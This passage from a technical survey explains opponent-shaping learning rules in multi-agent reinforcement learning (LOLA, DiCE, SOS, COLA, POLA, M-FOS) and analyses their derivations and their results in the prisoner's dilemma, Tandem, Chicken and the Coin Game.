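If agent 1 is naive, the slope of its payoff in $r$ is $-y$. With $y$ held fixed, copying only lowers its payoff, so $r$ falls whenever agent 2 cooperates at all. The slope of agent 2's payoff in $y$ is $2r - 1$, which is positive only while $r$ exceeds 0.5. (This is the undiscounted version of the 0.52 threshold for naive learners.) Once $r$ drops below 0.5, agent 2 also cooperates less and less.

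A LOLA agent 1 predicts that agent 2 will move by $\Delta y = \eta(2r-1)$. The two factors of the extra term are easy to find. Agent 1's return rises by $2 - r$ per unit of $y$, and agent 2's slope rises by 2 per unit of $r$. The LOLA slope in $r$ is thus

$$-y + 2\eta\,(2-r).$$

At $r = y = 0.5$ this equals $-0.5 + 3\eta$, so reciprocity grows once the look-ahead rate exceeds 1/6.

Both agents take steps of size 0.1 from that point. Over two updates, a naive agent 1 lowers $r$ from 0.5 to 0.45 and then to 0.40, and agent 2 cooperates slightly less, with $y = 0.49$. A LOLA agent with $\eta = 0.5$ instead raises $r$ to 0.6 and then to 0.69, and $y$ rises to 0.52. The forecasting learner of Zhang and Lesser would behave like the naive one here. The slope it follows is minus its forecast of $y$, and since a probability can't be negative, no forecast would lead it to copy more.

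The example also shows how close reciprocity is to extortion. Agent 2 learns to cooperate fully ($y = 1$) for any $r$ above 0.5, and the returns are then $V^1 = -r$ and $V^2 = 2r - 3$. With $r = 1$, both agents get −1. With $r$ just above 0.5, agent 1 gets about −0.5 and agent 2 gets about −2, hardly more than it would get from mutual defection. An agent 1 that looked ahead to the end of agent 2's learning would therefore copy just over half of agent 2's cooperation.

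With $\eta = 0.5$, the one-step rule keeps raising $r$ until it reaches 1, because in the formula a higher $r$ still makes agent 2 more cooperative even when agent 2 already cooperates in every round. At $r = y = 0$, a naive learner's slope is zero but the LOLA slope is $4\eta$, so $r$ climbs past 0.5 and agent 2 starts to cooperate. In both cases the rule is more cooperative than a correct forecast would justify, because the formula ignores the limits on $y$. Meulemans and colleagues found that, in the full game, LOLA pairs cooperate when they look a few steps ahead but try to extort each other when they look many steps ahead.

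### Estimating the terms from play

In larger games nobody can compute the returns exactly, so the agent has to estimate both factors from sampled episodes. For $\nabla_{\theta^2}V^1$ an ordinary policy gradient will do, with agent 2's actions and agent 1's rewards. For the other factor, Foerster and colleagues derived

$$\nabla_{\theta^1}\nabla_{\theta^2}V^2 \approx \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r^2_t \Big(\sum_{l\le t}\nabla_{\theta^1}\log\pi^1(u^1_l\mid s_l)\Big)\Big(\sum_{l\le t}\nabla_{\theta^2}\log\pi^2(u^2_l\mid s_l)\Big)^{\!\top}\Big],$$

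where $r^2_t$ is agent 2's reward in round $t$. The formula credits each of agent 2's rewards to pairs of earlier choices, one by each agent. Roughly, if agent 2 does well when its own cooperation goes together with cooperation by agent 1, then more cooperation by agent 1 in those situations will push agent 2's next update towards cooperating. The derivation relies on the agents choosing their actions independently in any given situation. The probability of an episode then splits into a part that depends only on $\theta^1$ and a part that depends only on $\theta^2$, and each derivative acts on one part.

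The estimate is right on average but noisy. For each update, Foerster and colleagues ran a batch of 4,000 episodes in parallel with the policies held fixed. OpenAI listed the resulting demand for memory and computation among the method's drawbacks.

Standard software couldn't produce this estimate automatically. In *DiCE*, Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2018) traced the difficulty to the usual policy-gradient method, which treats sampled returns as fixed numbers. This works for first derivatives, but it leaves agent 2's estimated step with no explicit dependence on agent 1's parameters, so differentiating through that step loses terms. In a one-parameter example where the true second derivative is −4, the usual method gives −2. DiCE multiplies each reward by a factor that always equals 1 but whose derivatives account for how the parameters affect the probability of every action that could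 have influenced that reward. The result can then be differentiated any number of times without losing terms.

With DiCE, a LOLA agent no longer needs the first-order expansion. It simulates episodes, updates a copy of the opponent, repeats this for any number of look-ahead steps, and differentiates its own return through the chain of updates. In the iterated dilemma, with batches of only 64 episodes, the original LOLA did not learn stably, while the DiCE version reached highly cooperative outcomes, averaged over five runs.

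The requirement to know the opponent's parameters is harder to defend. An adversary would normally hide them. Foerster and colleagues therefore also tested a version that fits a model of the opponent to its observed moves, choosing the parameters that make those moves most likely:

$$\hat\theta^2 = \arg\max_{\theta^2}\sum_t \log\pi_{\theta^2}(u^2_t\mid s_t)$$

The agent keeps refitting its model of the opponent to recent play, because the opponent keeps changing, and uses $\hat\theta^2$ in place of $\theta^2$ in the LOLA update rule. For a neural network, the fit can't recover the real parameters even in principle, because many different sets of weights produce the same behaviour. Using the estimate adds noise and bias to the update. The agent still needs to be given the opponent's payoffs, and OpenAI named inferring them from the opponent's observed learning as a future goal.

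### What pairs of LOLA agents learned

Foerster and colleagues trained 50 pairs of each kind, with memory-one policies, on the iterated prisoner's dilemma and iterated matching pennies. The returns below are per round, with standard deviations in brackets. In matching pennies the average return is zero by definition, so only the standard deviation is informative.

| Pair | Dilemma: tit-for-tat | Dilemma: return | Pennies: equilibrium play | Pennies: spread of returns |
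|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive, exact gradients | 20.8% | −1.98 (0.14) | 0.0% | 0.37 |
| LOLA, exact gradients | 81.0% | −1.06 (0.19) | 98.8% | 0.02 |
| Naive, sampled gradients | 20.0% | −1.98 (0.00) | 13.2% | 0.19 |
| LOLA, sampled gradients | 66.4% | −1.17 (0.34) | 93.2% | 0.06 |

The tit-for-tat column is hard to interpret. It is described as the probability of agents playing tit-for-tat, but it can't be the share of runs in which they did, since 20.8% of 50 isn't a whole number. And if a fifth of the naive pairs had played tit-for-tat with each other, their average return would have been about −1.8, not −1.98. The returns are clearer evidence, and the LOLA pairs' returns are close to −1, the return for mutual cooperation.

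LOLA pairs learned to cooperate conditionally. Both agents usually cooperated in the first round and after mutual cooperation. If only agent 2 cooperated in a round, agent 1 usually cooperated in the next and agent 2 usually defected, as tit-for-tat prescribes.

Later studies have reproduced LOLA's cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma for agents with five adjustable probabilities. Lee and colleagues got −1.04 for LOLA pairs in 2026, and *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2022) also found cooperation. In the 2022 experiments, however, LOLA often ended in defection when neural networks represented the policies.

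In single-round matching pennies, the extra term produces exactly the same pull toward 50/50 as Zhang and Lesser's forecast. Again let $a$ and $b$ be the players' distances from playing 50/50. Agent 1's return is $4ab$, which has slope $4a$ in $b$. Agent 2's return is $-4ab$, and its slope in $b$ is $-4a$, which changes by −4 per unit of $a$. The LOLA term is therefore $4a \times (-4) \times \eta = -16\eta a$. In Foerster and colleagues' interpretation, moving away from 50/50 to exploit the opponent raises the immediate return but makes the agent easier to exploit after the opponent's next step.

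They also entered the exact-gradient version in a round robin against four established learners: a naive Q-learner, a Q-learner that tracks both players' actions, and two that gradually raise the probability of the action with the highest estimated value. One of these two, "Win or Learn Fast", learns faster when it is losing. Each pair played 1,000 episodes of 200 rounds. LOLA had the highest average return in the dilemma, even though Q-learners don't update the way LOLA assumes, and finished near the middle in matching pennies. But the contest was uneven, because LOLA had both players' exact returns and slopes.

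The Coin Game tested whether LOLA could work with neural networks. Each agent saw the grid as an image and used a small recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step. Pairs of LOLA agents took coins of their own colour about 80% of the time, or about 60% when they had to estimate each other's parameters.

The result with an estimated opponent is weaker than its percentage suggests. Under the game's scoring, if a share $s$ of coins goes to the right player, the pair scores $1 - 2(1-s) = 2s - 1$ points per coin. That is 0 for naive pairs, which collect coins indiscriminately, 0.6 at 80% and 0.2 at 60%. So the pairs with an estimated opponent scored about a fifth of the points per coin that full cooperation would give, and their learning was also less stable. Even the 80% may depend on the set-up. In Zhao and colleagues' version of the Coin Game, LOLA agents soon learned to always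 defect, though the two sets of results aren't directly comparable.

### Choosing a learning rule

Pairing two agents of the same kind doesn't show what happens when only one agent shapes the other's learning, or whether shaping benefits the agent that does it. Foerster and colleagues therefore played the learning rules against each other in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, using exact gradients. They included a *second-order* LOLA agent, which assumes that its opponent is a LOLA agent and differentiates through the opponent's LOLA step. Each result lists the row player's return first.

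| | Naive | LOLA | Second-order LOLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Naive** | −1.99, −1.99 | −1.54, −1.28 | −1.46, −1.46 |
| **LOLA** | −1.28, −1.54 | −1.04, −1.04 | −1.14, −1.17 |

One can read this table as a game in which each player chooses a learning rule instead of a move. Switching from naive learning to LOLA raises a player's return from −1.99 to −1.28 against a naive opponent, and from −1.54 to −1.04 against a LOLA opponent. LOLA is therefore the dominant choice between these two rules, as defection is in the single-round dilemma, but here the dominant choice also leads to the best joint outcome. When one player switches to LOLA, the other player's return rises too, whichever rule that player uses.

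The naive learner gains from being shaped, though less than its shaper does. It gets −1.54 against LOLA, compared with −1.99 against another naive learner. Measured from the mutual-defection payoff of −2, the LOLA agent's surplus is 0.72 and the naive learner's is 0.46, a ratio of about 1.6. This is well below the factor of 3 in Press and Dyson's main example, and well short of the nearly complete extortion that would give agent 1 its highest payoff in the copying example. The figures are averages, though, and could combine runs that ended fairly with runs that ended in much harsher extortion. The same unequal but mutual gain appears with other payoffs. In the tournament of Lee and colleagues, where mutual defection yields 1 and mutual cooperation 3, LOLA with an estimated opponent averaged 2.90 against a naive learner, which averaged 2.60.

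The table shows no sign of an arms race in which players gain by shaping other shapers at ever higher orders. A second-order agent, which tries to shape a first-order shaper, does worse than a first-order agent against both LOLA (−1.17 compared with −1.04) and a naive learner (−1.46 compared with −1.28). Against a LOLA opponent, neither naive learning nor second-order shaping improves on LOLA, so a pair of LOLA agents is an equilibrium of this three-rule game. A pair of second-order agents might be another equilibrium, but the table doesn't include that match.

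How much this equilibrium matters depends on which other learning rules the players can choose. Foerster and colleagues compared the rules at a single step size and did not claim to prove that LOLA dominates other gradient-based rules. They also noted that they had tried only gradient-based exploiters. An adversary could instead search globally for a policy that exploits a LOLA learner, and they expected such a policy to exist unless LOLA is itself an equilibrium among learning rules. Later shapers that plan over a whole learning run did exploit LOLA.

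## What LOLA assumes wrongly about its opponent, and the repairs (2018–2022)

A LOLA agent predicts that its opponent will take one naive learning step, and it chooses its own update to influence that step. If the opponent also uses LOLA, the prediction is wrong, because the opponent's actual step includes a shaping term too. Each agent expects only the other to adapt. Pairs of LOLA agents still cooperated in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, but *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (Letcher et al.) presents a simple game in which two LOLA agents end up worse off than two naive learners.

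### The Tandem game

Two cyclists sit on a tandem facing opposite ways and pedal with forces $x$ and $y$, where a negative number means pedalling backwards. The game uses losses, which the players try to make as small as possible:

$$L^1 = (x+y)^2 - 2x, \qquad L^2 = (x+y)^2 - 2y$$

The squared term penalises forces that don't cancel out, and the other terms reward each cyclist for pedalling forwards. With $s = x+y$, the slope of each player's loss in their own variable is $2(s-1)$, so naive learners come to rest wherever $s = 1$. Their summed loss, $2s(s-1)$, is zero there.

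Now let both players use LOLA with look-ahead rate $\eta$. At $s=1$, agent 1 would gain if $y$ fell. If it raises $x$ by one unit, a naive agent 2 would lower $y$ by $2\eta$ in response, so agent 1 pedals harder. Agent 2 does the same for the same reason, and neither gives way. With the rule that Foerster and colleagues used, they stop only when the cost of pushing balances the expected concession:

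$$2(s-1) - 4\eta s = 0, \quad\text{so}\quad s = \frac{1}{1-2\eta}.$$

At $\eta = 0.1$ this gives $s = 1.25$ and a summed loss of 0.625. Letcher and colleagues called this behaviour "arrogant".

The version of LOLA they analysed keeps the middle term of the derivation, which Foerster and colleagues dropped. In this game, keeping it makes the outcome worse. Once $s$ exceeds 1, each agent also forecasts that the other will back off unprompted, so it backs off less. The agents settle at $s = (1-2\eta)/(1-4\eta)$, which at $\eta = 0.1$ is 4/3, with a summed loss of 8/9. In 300 simulated runs, the average loss per player was 4/9, as predicted.

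Against a naive learner, LOLA's forecast is correct. With the original rule, $s$ settles at $1/(1-\eta)$ while $x$ keeps rising and $y$ keeps falling, so the LOLA agent's loss falls without limit and the naive learner's rises without limit. Each player therefore does better with LOLA than with naive learning, whichever rule the other uses. But two LOLA players who start from the same force lose about 0.31 each, where two naive learners would lose nothing, so the choice of learning rule is itself a prisoner's dilemma. LOLA was also the dominant choice in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, but there it helped both players.

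LOLA also wrongly treats the opponent's next step as a response to the parameters that the agent is still choosing. Both players update at once, so the opponent can't react to the new parameters until the following step.

### Stable Opponent Shaping

The resting points at $s=1$ are *stable fixed points*, the multiplayer counterpart of local minima. At such a point, the slope of each player's loss in its own parameters is zero, and the matrix of second derivatives is positive semidefinite. Letcher and colleagues preferred stable fixed points to Nash equilibria as a target for learning. If both players have the loss $xy$, for example, $(0,0)$ is a Nash equilibrium, but raising $x$ while lowering $y$ would reduce both losses without limit.

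Zhang and Lesser's forecasting rule, which Letcher and colleagues named LookAhead, leaves these points alone, because every part of its update contains a slope that is zero there. LOLA's shaping term generally isn't zero there. Stable Opponent Shaping, or SOS, mixes the two rules:

$$\xi_p = \xi_0 - p\,\eta\,\chi$$

Here $\xi_0$ holds both players' LookAhead slopes, $\chi$ holds their shaping terms, and $p$ lies between 0 and 1. With $p=0$ the rule is LookAhead, and with $p=1$ it is LOLA with the middle term. At each update, SOS sets $p$ to the smaller of two limits:

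- If shaping pulls against the LookAhead direction, $p$ must be small enough for the combined step to keep at least a fixed share of its movement in that direction.
- If the naive slopes are small, which means that a fixed point may be near, $p$ can be at most their squared length.

In the Tandem game with $\eta = 0.1$ and the settings of Letcher and colleagues, these limits give $p = 0.5$ at LOLA's resting point, $s = 4/3$. Under LOLA the two terms cancel exactly at that point, so halving the shaping term lets both players lower $s$. By $s = 1.1$, $p$ has fallen to 0.08. In the experiments, SOS pairs reached $s = 1$ and averaged a loss of zero.

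Letcher and colleagues proved that, for small enough step sizes, SOS converges to a stable fixed point if it starts close to one, and that it can converge only to fixed points. From a random start near a strict saddle, such as $(0,0)$ in the $xy$ game, it almost surely moves away. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, SOS pairs mostly learned tit-for-tat and had nearly the same losses as LOLA pairs, while LookAhead and naive pairs mostly defected.

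The guarantee doesn't cover which fixed point the players will reach, and some are bad for everyone. Slopes are also small near mutual defection, so a rule that stops shaping whenever slopes are small could trap the players there. Letcher and colleagues set the threshold for "small" low in the prisoner's dilemma to avoid this. SOS also keeps LOLA's false assumption about the opponent and only limits the harm it causes.

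### Higher orders of LOLA, and COLA

One way to correct the belief is to model the opponent as a LOLA agent, as the second-order agent of Foerster and colleagues does. But if two second-order agents meet, each takes the other for a first-order agent. *Meta-Value Learning* (2023) points out that the mismatch recurs at every order. If $h_i^n$ is player $i$'s step at order $n$, and $h_i^0$ is the naive step, then

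$$h_1^{n+1} = -\eta\,\nabla_1 L^1(\theta^1,\;\theta^2 + h_2^n),$$

and likewise for player 2.

*COLA* (Willi, Letcher and colleagues, 2022) studied what happens as the order rises. If the steps and their derivatives converge, two agents at the limit correctly predict each other's steps. In the Tandem game with $\eta=0.1$, they converge quickly, and the measured mismatch between the assumed and actual steps falls from 0.08 for LOLA to 0.000002 at the sixth order. With $\eta = 1$, however, the step at order $n$ is $2^{n+2} - 2(1+x+y)$, which grows without bound. Each order also requires a further order of derivatives.

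Their method, Consistent LOLA or COLA, looks for the end point directly. It seeks two update functions $f_1$ and $f_2$ that satisfy the *consistency equations* for all parameters:

$$f_1(\theta^1,\theta^2) = -\eta\,\nabla_1\big[L^1(\theta^1,\;\theta^2+f_2(\theta^1,\theta^2))\big]$$
$$f_2(\theta^1,\theta^2) = -\eta\,\nabla_2\big[L^2(\theta^1+f_1(\theta^1,\theta^2),\;\theta^2)\big]$$

Each player's step is thus the best small change given the step the other actually takes, including how that step depends on the first player's parameters. COLA represents the two functions as neural networks. It samples pairs of parameters and trains the networks to shrink the difference between the two sides of each equation. This training needs only second derivatives. The trained networks then supply the players' updates in the game.

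Economists had a similar idea much earlier, the *consistent conjectural variations equilibrium*, in which each player's strategy agrees with what its opponent conjectured. *Consistent Conjectural Variations Equilibrium* (Calderone and colleagues, 2023) traces the concept to work from 1924. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) escapes the regress differently, by letting shapers learn against each other without built-in models of each other's learning rules.

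Letcher had suggested that LOLA's arrogance came from its inconsistency, but the COLA paper, which he co-wrote, refutes this. Its formulas imply that in the Tandem game at $\eta=0.1$, the limit of higher-order LOLA settles at $s \approx 1.17$, with a summed loss of 0.4. That is less than half the loss of LOLA with the middle term, but still worse than naive learning. Willi and colleagues proved that for any look-ahead rate, no linear solution of the consistency equations preserves more than one of the game's stable fixed points. The timing error explains why, since a consistent agent knows what step its opponent will take but still chooses its own step as if the opponent's could respond at once.

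Consistent updates make training more stable at high look-ahead rates. In a zero-sum game with losses $xy$ and $-xy$, LOLA and SOS diverge from the equilibrium when the look-ahead rate $\eta$ exceeds 1. The linear consistent update converges at any look-ahead rate, and converges faster as the rate rises. In matching pennies with a high look-ahead rate, losses also tended to vary less during training when updates were more consistent.

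COLA's record in games with conflicting interests depends heavily on the look-ahead rate:

- **Iterated prisoner's dilemma.** At a rate of 0.03, COLA, LOLA and the other methods that Willi and colleagues tried all defected. At 1.0, COLA pairs came close to the best total payoff. They played a noisy policy that resembles tit-for-tat, though the paper's introduction doesn't count it as tit-for-tat. LOLA and SOS learned tit-for-tat at that rate, and higher-order LOLA diverged.
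- **Ultimatum game.** Player 1 offers to split 10 dollars either 5–5 or 8–2, and player 2 can reject the unfair split, leaving both with nothing. At low rates every method ended with the unfair split. At a high rate only COLA reached the fair one consistently.
- **Chicken.** At a high rate, SOS and LOLA with the first-order expansion crashed, which costs each player 100. COLA pairs swerved.

The last two results are weaker evidence for cooperation than they look. Both accepted splits in the ultimatum game divide the same 10 dollars, so the fair split gives player 2 more but doesn't increase the total. In Chicken, LOLA also swerved when it differentiated the opponent's step exactly instead of approximating it with the expansion. That version makes the same wrong assumption about the opponent, so the crashes came from the approximation.

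### POLA and the problem of parameters

LOLA's trouble with neural networks has a different cause. The size and direction of a gradient step depend on the network's parameters, and many different parameters can represent the same policy. Two sets of weights that produce the same behavior can therefore produce different behavior after one LOLA update, as Zhao and colleagues showed.

Zhao and colleagues then isolated the effect without a neural network. A memory-one policy is usually described by five numbers, each controlling the probability of cooperating in one situation. They mixed these numbers so that raising the one for "I cooperated and the other defected" also lowered cooperation in the other four situations. The game and the set of available memory-one policies stayed the same. LOLA reliably found tit-for-tat with the original numbers but never with the mixed ones.

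The problem is worse when an agent has to estimate its opponent's policy, because observed moves can't reveal which parameters the opponent uses.

Proximal LOLA, or POLA, measures the size of a step by how much behaviour changes. Agent 1 picks the new parameters $\phi^1$ that minimise

$$L^1\big(\pi_{\phi^1},\,\pi_{\phi^2(\phi^1)}\big) + \beta_{\text{out}}\,D\big(\pi_{\theta^1}\,\|\,\pi_{\phi^1}\big),$$

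where $D$ measures how differently the old and new policies act. It assumes that agent 2 will solve a similar problem in reply, with agent 1's new policy held fixed:

$$\phi^2(\phi^1) = \arg\min_{\phi^2}\; L^2\big(\pi_{\phi^1},\,\pi_{\phi^2}\big) + \beta_{\text{in}}\,D\big(\pi_{\theta^2}\,\|\,\pi_{\phi^2}\big)$$

A larger $\beta$ penalises changes in behaviour more heavily, so the step is smaller. Every term depends only on the policies, so if each problem has a unique solution, agents that behave the same before an update also behave the same after it. Replacing both losses with linear approximations and $D$ with the squared distance between parameters turns POLA into LOLA.

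These problems usually can't be solved exactly, so the practical versions take repeated gradient steps and achieve the invariance only approximately. *Outer POLA* uses exact losses but still models the opponent's reply as one ordinary gradient step. POLA-DiCE estimates everything from simulated episodes and can require a very large number of them for each update.

With memory-one policies, Zhao and colleagues counted a pair as having found tit-for-tat if it earned over 80% of the best joint reward and each player cooperated less than 65% of the time after a defection. They ran each setting 20 times and varied the benefit of cooperating. With neural networks, LOLA failed when that benefit was lower, while outer POLA still succeeded. Outer POLA also kept most of its success with the mixed numbers. Lee and colleagues later reproduced both results.

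POLA's advantage over LOLA persisted with recurrent networks that could see the whole history of play. Averaged over ten runs of the dilemma, POLA pairs came close to full cooperation, whereas LOLA pairs often learned to always defect. POLA agents cooperated conditionally, defecting against a program that always defected. POLA pairs also came close to the best cooperative score in the Coin Game. When they had to estimate each other's policies, they did about as well in the dilemma and slightly worse in the Coin Game.

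### Does a more accurate model produce cooperation?

Like LOLA agents, POLA agents each wrongly assume that the other ignores shaping, and Zhao and colleagues state that POLA is not consistent. Yet POLA agents cooperate more reliably than LOLA agents when their policies are neural networks.

Predicting an opponent's step accurately is different from trying to influence it. In Competitive Gradient Descent (Schäfer and Anandkumar, 2019), players choose steps that are best replies to each other in a simplified local version of the game, but neither tries to influence the other's step. Schäfer and Anandkumar believed that their method reproduced the higher orders of LOLA, but Willi and colleagues proved that it reproduces higher orders of LookAhead instead.

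| | Opponent assumed naive | Opponent's step forecast consistently |
|---|---|---|
| **No shaping term** | LookAhead: keeps stable fixed points, mostly defects in the dilemma | Competitive Gradient Descent: keeps stable fixed points, defects |
| **Shaping term** | LOLA: disturbs stable fixed points, learns tit-for-tat at high look-ahead rates | COLA: disturbs stable fixed points, mostly cooperates at high look-ahead rates |

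The results differ far more between rows than between columns. Both the cooperation and the arrogance come from trying to influence the other agent's step, and forecasting that step correctly is neither necessary nor sufficient for cooperation. In the clearest case, fourth-order LOLA in the dilemma at a look-ahead rate of 0.03, the agents defect even though they predict each other's steps almost perfectly, with a mismatch of about 0.0000001.

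COLA's networks never became very consistent in the dilemma, so this evidence doesn't show what a fully consistent pair would do there. At the low rate their mismatch was 0.16, compared with 0.002 for plain LOLA. At the high rate it was about 1.06, much lower than fourth-order LOLA's 381.

COLA's consistency also requires the other player to use the matching update function, so a COLA agent would be wrong about a naive learner, which LOLA models correctly. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) again pursues cooperation through correct mutual prediction, but in a broader form. It changes more than the forecast inside LOLA's update, because its agents treat themselves as part of the world they predict and learn about their own behaviour as well as that of others.

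### What the repaired methods still need

SOS and COLA use both players' parameters, payoffs and gradients, and they fix the opponent's learning rule in advance. SOS assumes the opponent takes a naive step, and COLA assumes it follows the function that solves the equations. *Preference-based opponent shaping in differentiable games* (2024), a later method in the same line, still assumes full access to the opponent's learning algorithm, rewards and gradients.

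POLA relaxes only the need for the opponent's parameters, because it can use any model that reproduces the opponent's behaviour. *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* (2024) states that LOLA-type methods have only worked with full access to the opponent's parameters or gradients, but POLA's results with estimated policies are an exception. A POLA agent still needs the opponent's payoffs and an assumed learning rule, and in the experiments it also had enough information about the environment's rules to simulate play.

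Meulemans and colleagues note that if those assumptions are wrong, differentiating through them in detail can hurt. Even when they are right, the agent looks only one or a few updates ahead, and none of the three repairs gives it a reason to plan for the end of its opponent's learning.

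## Shaping over a whole learning run, and the exploitation of LOLA (2022–2024)

Lu and colleagues at the University of Oxford developed Model-Free Opponent Shaping (M-FOS), which maximises an agent's return over the opponent's whole learning run. In the matrix games, a run lasts 100 updates. M-FOS plays through many complete runs and keeps the strategies with the highest return, without using a formula for how the opponent learns. Some of these strategies turned out to exploit LOLA.

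### The meta-game

M-FOS treats the learning run itself as a game. One step of this *meta-game* is an inner episode, after which the opponent updates its policy. The state is the pair of policies that the players used in the last episode, which for memory-one policies means ten probabilities. The action is the policy that the M-FOS agent will play in the next episode, and the reward is the agent's return in that episode. If $\psi$ holds the weights of the network that picks the policies, training looks for

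$$\max_\psi\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} V^1(\theta^1_t,\theta^2_t)\Big], \qquad \theta^1_{t+1}\sim \pi_\psi(\cdot\mid\theta^1_t,\theta^2_t), \qquad \theta^2_{t+1}=f(\theta^1_t,\theta^2_t).$$

Here $f$ is the opponent's learning rule. The agent observes only the opponent's next policy, not $f$ or the opponent's payoffs. Between episodes, the agent can switch to any policy, while a naive opponent takes a single gradient step.

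Lu and colleagues trained the network in two ways. One was PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a common policy-gradient method that limits how much the policy changes per update. The other was a genetic algorithm, which randomly mutates the weights of 2,048 networks and breeds from the best one. Neither differentiates through the opponent's updates. Training still reinforces an action that lowers reward now but raises the total over the run by making the opponent more cooperative forty episodes later.

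The method needs a large supply of fresh opponents. After 100 episodes, both players return to random policies and the run starts again, and this repeats thousands of times. A simulation can do this easily, but it is hard to imagine how the method would work with an opponent who learns only once.

Two M-FOS agents can also train against each other, but if they learn independently in the meta-game, they can end in a bad equilibrium, just as naive learners do in the inner game. Lu and colleagues therefore train each agent against a naive learner with probability $\lambda$ and against another M-FOS agent otherwise. They lower $\lambda$ from 1 to 0, slowly enough that the agents always play nearly their best against the current mixture. The idea comes from John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten's *tracing procedure*, in which players begin with a shared guess about how a rational player behaves and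 then adjust to each other.

### Returns in the prisoner's dilemma

The table gives returns per round, averaged over the learning run, with the M-FOS agent's return listed first. M-MAML, a rival that Lu and colleagues built, learns a good starting policy and then updates it naively.

| Opponent | M-FOS trained with PPO | M-FOS trained with the genetic algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Naive learner | −0.51, −2.14 | −0.75, −1.69 |
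| LOLA | −1.03, −1.02 | −0.73, −2.09 |
| M-MAML | −0.84, −1.52 | −0.67, −1.86 |
| M-FOS | −1.01, −1.01 | not run |

A naive learner that meets the PPO version gets −2.14, less than the −2 it could guarantee itself by always defecting. This is also worse than it does against another naive learner (−1.98) and far worse than against LOLA (−1.52). The two returns imply that the learner cooperated in about 95% of rounds and the M-FOS agent in about 40%, since each act of cooperation lowers the cooperator's payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2.

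Pure extortion can't produce this result, because it has to leave the learner better off cooperating than defecting. The agent gets the rest by exploiting how slowly the learner adapts. It plays tit-for-tat until the learner is cooperative enough, then alternates between a policy that defects and one that resembles extortion. When the agent defects, the learner's next gradient step moves it towards defection, but not all the way. The agent then returns to the extortion-like policy, which rewards cooperation, and the learner drifts back. The learner is always responding to the previous episode's policy, so it never settles on a good response to either one.

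To remove this advantage, Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS against an opponent that sees the agent's next policy in advance and takes a thousand gradient steps towards its best reply. This made the M-FOS agent a Stackelberg leader, which could gain only from a policy to which cooperation was the best reply. The agent's average payoff was −0.71. The two players' payoffs against the learned policy fell close to a straight line that favoured the M-FOS agent, as in Press and Dyson's extortion. If the opponent's best reply was to cooperate in every round, the opponent got about −1.58, which would make the agent's surplus over mutual defection three times the opponent's. The limit for such a leader is −0.5, as in the copying example. According to Lu and colleagues, M-FOS was the first learning algorithm to find extortion. Dharna and colleagues list extortion next to LOLA's tit-for-tat as a strategy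 that agents discovered independently.

For each match, Lu and colleagues reported the better of two training methods, PPO and a genetic algorithm. Their headline result against LOLA, −0.73 for M-FOS to −2.09 for LOLA, comes from the genetic algorithm. With PPO, M-FOS and LOLA drew at nearly full cooperation. Against naive learners, PPO does better than the genetic algorithm. So no single version of M-FOS achieved both headline results, and each result came from an agent trained specifically against that opponent.

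The result is still strong evidence that LOLA is exploitable, and a genetic algorithm is the kind of global search that Foerster and colleagues had expected to exploit it. LOLA cooperated in about 82% of rounds and the M-FOS agent in about 36%. LOLA had the advantage of knowing its opponent's payoffs, though it wrongly assumed the opponent was a naive learner, and M-FOS had the advantage of having trained against LOLA.

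M-FOS agents scored −1.01 against copies of themselves and largely played tit-for-tat. LOLA pairs scored −1.09 in the same experiments. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *The Sweeping Powers of Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (an article written with comments from several of the method's developers) infers that a world full of M-FOS agents would be as cooperative as possible. That goes beyond the experiment, because the training schedule ends with each agent meeting only M-FOS agents trained in the same way. The article also leaves open whether two M-FOS agents sometimes converge to bad equilibria.

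The article also describes a variant that maximises the average reward of both players, which steered every opponent it played to full mutual cooperation. The ability to steer a learner can therefore serve either selfish or cooperative goals. With the selfish objective, none of the trained opponents learned to punish extortion by refusing to cooperate, as some people do.

### Chicken, where commitments collide

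In Lu and colleagues' version of Chicken, two drivers who both swerve each get 0. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 1. If neither does, each gets −100. Going straight every time is a commitment, as it was for Bully.

After one update from most random starts, LOLA makes this commitment, going straight with high probability, and it averages 0.94 against a naive learner. Two LOLA agents average −85.96 each. Every outcome other than a crash sums to zero, so they must be crashing in about 86% of rounds. Each predicts that the other will yield, as in the Tandem game. Willi and colleagues had attributed LOLA's crashes in Chicken to its first-order approximation. But the LOLA rule in these experiments differentiates through the opponent's actual step, so the approximation can't be the whole explanation.

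M-FOS plans over 100 updates, but it lost to LOLA here, −0.94 to 0.87, because LOLA committed first. By default, M-FOS starts from a random policy and can choose its own only from the second episode on, when LOLA is already heading straight. When Lu and colleagues let M-FOS choose its opening policy as well, it won, 0.5 to −1.5. M-MAML, which also chooses its opening policy, lost to LOLA only narrowly, −0.42 to 0.40.

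M-FOS pairs averaged −0.01, so they avoided nearly all crashes. They had trained together, though, which LOLA's rule makes no provision for.

### The Coin Game and the price of searching

A neural network has too many weights to serve as a state or an action in the meta-game, so for the Coin Game, Lu and colleagues split the agent in two. One recurrent network processes the previous episode's play and produces a short vector. The other receives that vector and plays the next episode. The agent sees only what happens on the grid, not the opponent's weights. Runs were much shorter, at 16 episodes of 16 moves.

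M-FOS scored 44.26 against a PPO learner, which scored −24.62. Two M-FOS agents playing each other scored 20.56 each, and two PPO learners scored 4.25 each. M-FOS therefore scored more than twice as much against the PPO learner as in self-play, but the pair's total fell by half, from 41 to 20. The PPO learner took a growing share of coins of its own colour over the run, so the M-FOS agent was teaching it to cooperate while exploiting it.

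Fung, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping*, studied how much experience is needed to learn in the meta-game. They replaced the continuous space of policies with a grid and used a learner that explores each combination of state and action until it has seen it often enough. The grid grows exponentially with the number of parameters. With ten levels for each probability, there are $10^5$ memory-one policies, $10^{10}$ pairs of them, and $10^{15}$ combinations of a pair with a next policy. Their bound on the number of samples is therefore exponential in the number of states and actions of the inner game, and in the number of agents. In matching pennies, the measured number of samples also grew exponentially.

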